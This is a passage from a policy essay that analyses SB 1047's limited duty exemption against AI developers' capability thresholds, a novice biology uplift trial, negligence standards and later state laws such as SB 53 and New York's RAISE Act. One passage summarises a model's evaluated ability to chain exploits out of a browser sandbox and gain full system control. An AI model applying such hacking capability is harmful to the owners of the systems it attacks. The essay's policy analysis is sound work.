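Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company adopted voluntarily, placed the burden of proof much as SB 1047 did. A model needed stronger protections unless the company had determined that it was sufficiently far below the capability thresholds that required them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having determined that the model required them. The company designed them to stop people from using the model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop sophisticated non-state attackers from stealing its weights.

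Opus 4 had done clearly better on the most important tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic wrote in its report on the decision that it therefore "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described the worry that a novice terrorist might use the model to make a much more destructive weapon than he could otherwise. Kaplan said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but he did not claim to know that it was risky.

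OpenAI reached a similar position two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but as a precaution it treated the model as having High capability. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, was not certain either, but thought releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

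Test scores alone do not seem to have forced that decision. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, a post reviewing the company's test report on a blog about AI developers' safety claims, the model performed much like earlier ones such as o3, released in April 2025. The company's models were still approaching the High threshold in biology that June, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If performance had barely changed, the company had probably become less willing to vouch for the model.

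In August 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating, again without definitive evidence. Greenblatt had predicted that GPT-5 would probably not have hazardous capabilities. The rating does not prove him wrong, but it suggests that OpenAI would have been reluctant to certify that the model lacked those capabilities.

These cases support the coalition's argument less than they appear to, because a company that cannot rule out a capability may have decided that safeguards were cheaper than better tests. Anthropic said one advantage of acting early was that it could refine the ASL-3 protections before it needed them, and it reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. If a legal exemption had been at stake, a company might have paid for the further testing first.

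That explanation does not fit GPT-6 Astra, where caution disrupted OpenAI's own work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, the level above High, and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. After more testing, it concluded on September 1 that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had built a chain of exploits that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

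OpenAI resolved the doubt in 25 days because hacking is unusually easy to test. Testers can attack a real copy of the target software, and a working exploit shows that the model can hack it. Astra scored 100 percent on one benchmark, but OpenAI worried that it might have been exposed to the answers, so the company built a second set of tests from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While working on that set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Biological tests can't come as close to the real harm, so a developer may stay uncertain about a model's biological capabilities for much longer.

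### Thresholds that developers judged uncrossed

Developers have also ruled out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025 and less capable than Opus 4, did not need ASL-3 protections. In the announcement that left this question open for Opus 4, Anthropic ruled out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3. So the coalition was wrong if it meant that testing could never support a negative finding.

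By 2026 Anthropic was dividing chemical and biological risk into two levels, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making novel ones. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 in June, but called that "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

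Neither company was applying the test in SB 1047, and the differences are large enough to change the answer.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, weapons | Enable mass casualties in a way that would be significantly harder without a non-exempt covered model |
| High, biology | Meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm |
| CB-1 | Help with making known chemical or biological weapons |
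| CB-2 | Help with making novel chemical or biological weapons |
| SB 1047, cyberattacks | Enable at least $500 million of damage through attacks on critical infrastructure, again in a way that would be significantly harder without a non-exempt covered model |
| Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction |

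The bill's weapons category covered both new and known weapons, whether the attacker was a novice or an expert. A model that helped trained chemists make a known nerve agent could therefore have had a hazardous capability under the bill without reaching CB-2 or meeting OpenAI's definition of High.

In another respect the bill was more lenient. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 safeguards at help beyond what people could do without large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Under the bill, the baseline was what people could do with smaller models and exempt ones still available. If a smaller model gave an attacker the same help as the model being assessed, Anthropic might still have counted that help, but it would not have counted under the bill.

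Some of Anthropic's recent findings rest on comparison with another model, as the bill's pre-training exemption did. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Greenblatt had worried that chance variation would make such a consistent result hard to get, but it does happen when the gap between two models is wide enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one.

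That reasoning shows that a model adds little to existing danger, not that it is harmless. It would have met the bill's comparison rule only if the stronger model was itself exempt or manifestly harmless. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, so a developer could hardly have used it to show that a weaker model could not help make weapons. The exemption also depended on a yes-or-no answer, whereas Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026, according to the same summary, puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall level of risk.

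### A trial with 153 novices

A more direct way to measure biological risk is to give beginners a laboratory and see whether AI helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was adeno-associated virus, which biologists use to carry genes into cells.

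The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from August 7, both of which their developers had treated as possibly dangerous.

Its main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), as did five people without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

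The AI group did somewhat better on other tasks. About 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded roughly six days sooner. The researchers split the four tasks after basic pipetting into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. After the trial, they fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

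The participants were not ideal testers. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although judging the health of cells depends partly on what they look like. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Someone with more training might have got much more out of the same models. But participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone apparently did not help.

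### What certificate the trial would support

A developer could truthfully have certified the trial's methods and results. It is less clear whether it could also have truthfully certified, based on them, that its model qualified for the exemption.

A developer could have accurately stated in its certificate that the trial found no significant difference, but it could not have relied on that result to justify an exemption. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the researchers would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

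The interval is more useful because it limits how large the effect could plausibly have been. For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 7 in 100 novices would finish without AI, about 9 in 100 would finish with it, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 16. A developer could argue that going from 7 to 9 did not make the work "significantly" easier, a word the bill did not define. That would be harder to argue if the number rose to 16.

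The trial's comparison also made AI look more helpful than the bill's comparison would have. The internet group had no AI, whereas the bill's comparison would have assumed that attackers could still use smaller models and exempt ones. Those models might have provided some of whatever help the AI group got.

Other gaps in the trial's evidence weaken the developer's case. The trial measured only novices, while the bill's definition covered help to anyone. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project, so the results are little evidence of how much a model would help with those tasks. Nobody fine-tuned the models or built special tools around them, although the June 5 text required testing to take into account such modifications by experts. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.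 The models they tested are now old, and Anthropic's doubts about Mythos 5 concern a newer model and better-equipped attackers.

The trial could have supported a narrow certification that mid-2025 models probably did not transform what an unaided beginner could do in a laboratory. The exemption required much more, because it also called for reasonable assurance about experts and modified models, with a margin for safety.

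### The June 5 test applied to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 5

Developers rarely publish how many operations they use in training, so outsiders cannot be sure whether Claude Opus 4 or Claude Opus 5 would have been a covered model. If both were covered, neither would have had a good claim to the exemption.

Opus 4 could not have qualified by comparison with Sonnet 3.7, because it was stronger. After training, Anthropic would have needed reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one, but Kaplan himself used the word "close". He was speaking of Anthropic's threshold, but the danger he described fits the bill's category of mass casualties well. An executive who shared his view could not honestly have claimed the exemption.

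Losing the exemption would probably have affected Anthropic little, since the company had already decided on strong safeguards. It ran classifiers that checked users' questions and the model's answers, and it limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights unnoticed. Neither measure would have helped a developer that published its weights.

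Anthropic's doubt could also have affected its competitors. Under the June 5 text of SB 1047, a mistaken claim to an exemption was unreasonable if the developer had ignored a risk that another developer had identified in a comparable model. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent two months after Anthropic published its concerns about Opus 4. If OpenAI had claimed an exemption for ChatGPT agent without addressing those concerns, and the model had turned out to be dangerous, the company would have struggled to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

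Sonnet 3.7 would have had a much better claim to the exemption than Opus 4, if it was large enough to need an exemption. Anthropic's policy required a safe distance from the threshold, much as the bill required a margin, and the company judged that Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3. On that reading, Anthropic's best model would have qualified in February 2025, but its successor would have failed in May. Greenblatt expected that exempt models might be very common. That would have been true at the frontier only briefly, although models further behind could have continued to qualify.

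Opus 5 would have failed more clearly. Anthropic treated it as able to help with known weapons, which were enough under the bill, so the finding that it stayed below CB-2 would have been irrelevant. The company's best remaining argument would have been that smaller or exempt models already gave attackers the same help. Astra could not have used that argument about known weapons, because its dangerous capability was hacking. A model that can find and exploit new flaws across many critical systems could almost certainly enable $500 million of damage.

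In 2026, the exemption would have been hard to apply to a model like Sonnet 5. It could not have qualified by comparison with Mythos 5, which would not have been exempt. Its own results were fairly reassuring, since Anthropic considered its help to people who could not otherwise make chemical or biological weapons to be limited, though it acknowledged some uncertainty. The bill did not specify how much doubt was acceptable, so a court would have had to decide whether these results provided reasonable assurance.

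## Whether reasonable care did the exemption's work

After the Assembly committee removed the exemption in June 2024, the bill gave the developer of a harmless covered model the same safety duties as the developer of a dangerous one. In August, Senator Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, which requires fewer precautions when the risk is lower. This restored part of the exemption's relief, because the developer could have spent less on safeguards. But it would still have had to publish a protocol, build a shutdown system, record its tests and pay for an audit every year.

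### Reasonable assurance for every covered model

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed amendments that kept the phrase "reasonable assurance" and its definition, but applied the phrase to the risk of critical harm instead of to hazardous capabilities. The amendments also removed the margin for safety and the words "come close".

The new test was easier to pass, since a developer could rely on its own safeguards as well as on the model's limits. But while the June 5 version of the bill freed a developer from most of its duties if it gave reasonable assurance, the June 20 version made giving that assurance one of the duties. The developer also had to specify in advance which tests and results would provide the assurance. For a model much weaker than one already known to be harmless, the protocol could have been short, but the developer would still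 have needed one.

The committee also changed which kinds of help from a model counted as dangerous. The June 5 text excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. Staff thought this was too generous because it might have let off the creator of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, on the grounds that the creator could have used a knife instead. They replaced it with a narrower exception for information that was publicly accessible from other sources, and acknowledged that one of those sources might be another advanced AI model.

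The final text closed that gap by no longer counting covered models as an alternative source of information. Developers behind the frontier could no longer argue that an exempt model already gave people the same help. Under the June 5 text, such help did not count against a new model, but under the final text it could if no textbook, website or smaller model offered the same information.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

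On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. Its main objection was that the state could seek large penalties over the contents of a protocol even if nobody had been harmed. The company's leaders had spent months drafting its own Responsible Scaling Policy, but the first product launch under that policy still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic thought state officials were at least as likely to get such rules wrong.

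Anthropic proposed that developers publish a safety protocol of their own design, that the state punish them for lying about it or failing to follow it, and that they share liability if its defects contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic did not ask for the exemption back. Its closest suggestion was to let the state's Government Operations Agency raise the computing threshold as evidence about large models accumulated. That would have freed harmless models from the bill's requirements by size, a whole class at a time.

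The Appropriations Committee approved Wiener's amendments on August 15. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill's final text.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in the final text |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly granted: penalties required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions did not |
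| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Let that agency raise the computing threshold | Partly granted: the agency could also have lowered it |
| Remove references to perjury | Granted |
| Stop requiring exact, repeatable test plans before training | Mostly granted: developers had to record repeatable tests before release |
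| Remove the uniform pricing rules | Granted |
| Remove identity checks on computing customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused: the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Refused |

The amendments cut the Frontier Model Division from the bill but kept much of the state oversight. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, explains that the Government Operations Agency would take over the Division's three most important tasks: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models, which would have overseen this work, grew from five members to nine. Under the amendments, developers would also have sent the Attorney General annual "statements of compliance" and faced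 civil liability for false ones.

The amendments also reversed the conditions on the Attorney General's two main remedies. The California Legislature's June 5 text let a court fine a developer for a violation that had harmed nobody, but allowed an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final text required harm or imminent risk for a fine but not for an injunction.

Brookings was wrong about injunctions when it wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Calvin argued that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. If he was right, the Attorney General would have struggled to get an injunction against the developer of a harmless model.

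### What reasonable care means

Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, in its April analysis, cited section 1714(a) of the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Ordinary care, also called reasonable care, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Someone who sues for negligence must normally show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury.

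How much care is reasonable depends on the danger. Lawyers often illustrate this with a formula from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, in which a person should take a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent $500 million of damage. If the model has a 5 percent chance of causing that damage, the expected loss is $25 million, and a reasonable developer would install the safeguard. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $50,000, and the developer could reasonably do without it. Courts use the formula as a guide at most, and nobody can estimate P this precisely for an AI model, but it shows how a harmless model could have needed very little under the same standard as a dangerous one.

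In its July letter, Anthropic argued that AI developers have a duty to investigate possible catastrophic misuse of their models and take reasonable steps against it, because they can train the models to refuse. A laptop manufacturer, it said, is not responsible if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way of preventing the misuse.

The final text listed four considerations for a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

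- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had carried out the protocol;
- whether the protocol, on paper and in practice, was inferior, comparable or superior to those for comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

The list does not include a model's lack of dangerous capabilities. A developer could have cited that lack when defending its investigation of the risks, or pointed out that developers of comparably powerful models also took few precautions. That comparison resembles the old rule for exemption before training, but it compares developers' protocols, so a developer with a harmless model and a careless protocol might have fared badly. A short but adequate protocol would also have looked inferior if rivals had adopted elaborate ones to reassure customers.

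### Confidence in a result, care in reaching it

Reasonable assurance concerned how confident a developer could be in a result, while reasonable care concerned how the developer acted. A developer that still had a 10 percent doubt after thorough testing might have failed the assurance standard, but it could have met the care standard by taking precautions suited to that doubt.

Section 22603(c), an important rule in the final text, prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The rule did not refer to care, so a developer that had been careful but wrong might have broken it. However, courts would probably have treated avoiding unreasonable risk and taking reasonable care as nearly the same, because negligence law usually defines reasonable care as the care that avoids unreasonable risks.

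Calvin also explains that a developer would not have "materially enabled" a harm, and so would not have been responsible for it, if the criminal could as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch and access to the developer's model did not help. But the developer would have been responsible if its model combined information from obscure virology papers for someone making a biological weapon, even if every paper was public, because an ordinary person could not have done this.

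Unlike either standard, the exemption controlled which rules applied to a developer. A developer whose determination was correct did not have to show that each precaution it omitted was unnecessary.

Under the reasonable care standard, a developer would have had to decide which precautions its model needed, and might have learned only years later whether a court agreed. If the model had low capability, the developer would have had a strong argument for weaker safeguards. It would still have needed the protocol, the shutdown system and the audit, because the final text required these of every developer of a covered model regardless of risk.

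### One harmless model under three texts

Suppose another developer, Dogwood, spends $150 million on a model but trains it inefficiently. The model is harmless and weaker than Alder's exempt model on every relevant benchmark. Dogwood releases it on September 1, 2026 and withdraws it three years later. The penalties in the June 20 column are assumed to be the same as on June 5, because the committee had left changes to enforcement for later work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

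| | June 5 text | June 20 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main paperwork | One certificate before training | Protocol filed with the state; three annual certifications, the last with an auditor's certificate | Protocol published with redactions; three annual statements; at least three audit reports, also published with redactions |
| Testing | None required | Exact tests chosen before training; assessment before release | Testing procedure described before training; assessment and test records before release |
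| Legal exposure | Perjury for a knowingly false certificate; up to $15 million for a first violation of a remaining duty | Perjury for a knowingly false certification; up to $15 million for a first violation, even without harm | No perjury; up to $15 million for a first violation that causes harm or imminent risk; injunctions without harm |
| Certainty | Exempt if its determination is correct | Must show reasonable assurance | A court may have to decide what care was reasonable |

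The June 20 amendments made the biggest difference to Dogwood, as they did to Birch earlier. The final text then reduced Dogwood's legal exposure but added to its paperwork. The committee had made outside audits compulsory from 2028, and the final text moved the start to January 2026. Dogwood would also have had to keep its protocol, test records and audit reports until September 2034, five years after withdrawing the model.

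Some of the final duties would have required little of Dogwood. It would only have had to protect the model in ways that were "appropriate in light of the risks", and it could have concluded from its assessment that the model needed few safeguards or none. As under the June 20 text, it would rarely have had to report a safety incident. It could also have run the model to test it before completing the assessment, since the final text exempted "reasonable evaluation" from the rules on use.

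The protection from fines was incomplete, however. A court could impose a fine if the violation had caused any bodily injury, property damage or theft, not only a critical harm. If Dogwood neglected its security and a thief stole the model's weights, the Attorney General could have argued that the violation caused the theft and asked for up to $15 million, even though the model was useless for mass casualties. Under the bill as it stood on June 5, an exempt Dogwood would have had no security duty to violate.

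Suppose that Dogwood's model is just as harmless but stronger than any exempt model, and that its tests leave real doubt. The June 5 text would have helped Dogwood much less, because if it could not honestly claim an exemption, it would have kept the full duties and could have been fined even without harm. The final text would have suited it better, because Dogwood could have taken reasonable care without being confident that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI were in much this position in 2025, when they added safeguards because they could not rule out such capabilities. Reasonable care would have helped some frontier developers that could not have used the exemption, but it was a poor substitute for the exemption where a developer's model was plainly behind the frontier.

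### Verdicts on the final bill

Brookings expected the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care to make safety less rigorous. It also expected the law to become more certain, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years and reasonable assurance was less well established. It was probably right about safety for dangerous models. For harmless ones, less rigour was an advantage because it meant fewer unnecessary precautions. The gain in certainty is more doubtful. Courts had applied reasonable care to accidents and medical errors, but none had decided what care a developer owes when training a frontier model. A developer like Dogwood would have been more certain of its duties with the exemption.

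Mowshowitz wrote of the final text that "no one ever has to 'prove' anything". Developers did not have to prove that a model posed no danger, but they still had to document a great deal.

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It placed the new version about halfway between the original bill and the version it had proposed. Its first argument for the bill was that it would require every covered developer to adopt a protocol and be honest with the public about it. Some companies still had no protocol, and nothing stopped the others from making misleading statements about theirs.

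This is also an argument against the exemption, which Anthropic did not discuss. A developer whose model was exempt by comparison with another model would not have needed a protocol, so the public would have had to take its word that the model was harmless. But Anthropic judged the burden feasible "for companies like ours", which had already written such policies. A company entering the field with a weaker model would have had to write one from scratch.

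Anthropic's remaining worries were mostly about enforcement before any harm occurred. The Attorney General could still seek injunctions under any part of the bill, and auditors, following binding rules from the Government Operations Agency, would have had to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic thought this could produce clear standards if the state handled it well, or distract from safety if the state handled it badly. For a developer like Dogwood, a favourable audit would have been useful evidence of care, but it would not have bound a court.

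The amendments won over few opponents. On August 19, House Science Committee Democrats said the amendments added flexibility and clarity, but they still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### The veto and the complaint about size

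In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and the number of computations used to develop it, or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He objected that SB 1047 ignored smaller, specialised models that might be as dangerous as the large ones, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether its use involved a high-risk setting, critical decisions or sensitive data.

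The exemption would have done nothing about small models, which were outside the bill with or without it.

The exemption would have partly answered Newsom's complaint about basic functions, because the bill's safety duties would not have applied to any use of an exempt model. But Newsom wanted the rules to depend on how people used a system, and the exemption depended on what the model could do. Suppose a company uses a model only to summarise customers' emails, but the model could also help someone make a nerve agent. Newsom's complaint suggests that the email service should face lighter rules. Even with the exemption, the model's developer would have owed the full duties, and with good reason, because a thief who stole the weights could use the model to help make the nerve agent.

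Newsom also objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Exemption by testing would have partly met this objection, since it made a developer's duties depend on evidence about its own model. Under the final text, the only way to respond to evidence was to change the computing threshold, starting in 2027, and that would still have sorted models by size.

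Newsom did not mention the exemption or say that he would have signed a narrower bill. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. Wiener replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Keeping the exemption probably would not have saved the bill, because the industry groups that asked for the veto had opposed SB 1047 while the exemption was still in it.

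## How later state laws decide who owes which duties

On September 29, 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's next bill on the largest AI models. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, and the governor of Illinois signed a third in July 2026. The California and New York laws have no counterpart to the limited duty exemption, and Illinois legislators used both as their model. All three states still start with a threshold of computing power, and the duties of developers above it depend on their revenue.

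### SB 53: one threshold for models, another for companies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets no starting date for its main chapter, so the chapter has applied since January 1, 2026, under the state's general rule for new statutes. It covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same threshold, but SB 53 has no $100 million cost condition. The total under SB 53 includes the computing power a developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material changes. In the earlier example, Cedar stayed outside SB 1047 with a model trained on 0.8 × 10^26 operations. It would come under SB 53 if it used another 0.3 × 10^26 operations to improve that model.

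SB 53 mostly does not cover fine-tuning by anyone other than the original developer. A company is a *frontier developer* only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, a start-up that downloads Alder's model and spends $20 million training it in virology would not qualify. SB 1047's drafters had tried to use their 25 percent limit to settle who was responsible for such a model. SB 53 has no such limit and does not define derivative models.

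Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns the model's dangers. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks from its models, or silence or punish employees working on such risks who report a serious danger.

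The fuller duties apply to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it sets capability thresholds, assesses its models against them, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

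A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

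SB 53 only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing that September. The state does not set companies' thresholds or safeguards, and SB 53 has no rule against releasing a dangerous model.

Dogwood, whose harmless model cost $150 million to train, would be a frontier developer under SB 53. If its revenue were $400 million, it would have to publish the short report and do little else. At $600 million, it would also owe the framework and the risk summaries for the same model.

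Suppose a new company, Elm, has raised $3 billion from investors but earns only $40 million a year, and it spends $1 billion training the most dangerous model in the world. Elm would owe only the short report, whereas every version of SB 1047 would have imposed the full safety duties. The rule on affiliates covers a small laboratory owned by a large company, but not an independent one funded by investors.

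### What low capability is worth in California

A developer cannot become exempt from SB 53 by showing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, whether through test results or a comparison with a stronger model. The law's fuller duties stop applying to a developer only if its revenue falls.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk allows one argument from low capability. It excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so the developer of a model that only repeats what is in textbooks can report a low risk. The final text of SB 1047 also let a developer point to a smaller model as the alternative source, but SB 53 does not if that model is general-purpose. The exclusion affects which risks a developer has to count, not whether the law covers the developer.

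Capability matters more inside the framework, where a large developer describes how it applies safeguards "based on the results of assessments". Dogwood could publish its thresholds, find in testing that its model falls far below all of them, and add no safeguards. It would then avoid the most expensive duties by showing low capability, much as the exemption would have allowed. It would still have to maintain a framework, review it every year and report on each new model. The public would also see the thresholds and a summary of the results, whereas a certificate under SB 1047 would have gone to the Frontier Model Division.

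An earlier draft of SB 53 came closer to SB 1047's exemption. In July 2025 the bill required a large developer to publish how, "if at all", it excluded models from its safety protocol because they posed no material catastrophic risk. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July 16 hearing, contains amendments that apparently changed the test from models that "do not pose" such risks to models that are "incapable of" posing them. The amendments also limited transparency reports to models that the protocol covered. A company could therefore have exempted a model it judged harmless from much of the bill by publishing an explanation, instead of submitting a certificate under penalty of perjury. Under the "incapable" test, companies would again have faced the difficulty of proving a negative.

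That clause is not in the final law, and the September analysis does not explain why it was removed. It had probably lost most of its purpose. The July draft applied to all of a large developer's general-purpose models, including small ones, so the developer needed a way to exclude the trivial ones. By September, legislators had excluded every model below the computing threshold. This exempted small models without anyone having to judge their capabilities, but it left no way to exempt a harmless model above the threshold.

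### Reasonable mistakes and false assurances

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they handle those risks. Large developers also must not mislead people about their compliance with their frameworks. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

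A developer needs both halves of that defence. Suppose an executive announces that a model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, and is wrong. If the company had tested the model carefully, it has a good defence. If the executive sincerely believed the claim but nobody had run any tests, the company probably has none. Perjury under SB 1047 would have required something close to a deliberate lie, so SB 53 covers careless statements that the old certificate would not have. Its penalties are much lower, with a maximum of $1 million per violation and no prison, whereas Alder could have faced $15 million for a first violation of the safety duties after an unreasonable exemption.

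Only large frontier developers can face that fine. Elm must not mislead the public about its model, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if Elm does so, fails to publish a transparency report, or conceals an incident. The Attorney General might be able to use other laws, which SB 53 leaves in force, and employees can sue over retaliation. Even so, the companies with the fewest publishing duties also face the least legal risk for publishing something false. Under the June 5 text of SB 1047, by contrast, a knowingly false certificate could have been a crime regardless of the developer's revenue.

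Several of these features were concessions to opponents. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill's supporters had agreed since July to raise the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, add the defence for reasonable statements made in good faith, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and drop a requirement for outside audits.

### New York's rule against risky releases

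The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, was much closer to the final version of SB 1047. As passed by the legislature in 2025, it applied to developers that had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power, and had spent more than $100 million on such models in total. It prohibited them from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required appropriate safeguards before deployment.

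This version had no exemption, but low capability would have considerably reduced a developer's obligations. A harmless model creates no unreasonable risk, so its developer could have released it freely and argued that few or no safeguards were appropriate. The developer would still have had to publish a safety protocol and keep records of its tests.

The passed text also covered models made by *knowledge distillation*, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one. They counted if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing power. The smaller model also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so a developer could have argued that its distilled model was too weak to count. This requirement came closer to a capability test than anything in SB 53. But a start-up that spent only $6 million, all of it on distillation, would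 have been outside the law because it had not spent $100 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

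The amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replace almost all of the original act. They repeal the article that the legislature had passed and adopt California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold. They also remove the ban on risky releases, the rule on distilled models, and the Attorney General's express power to seek injunctions under the act.

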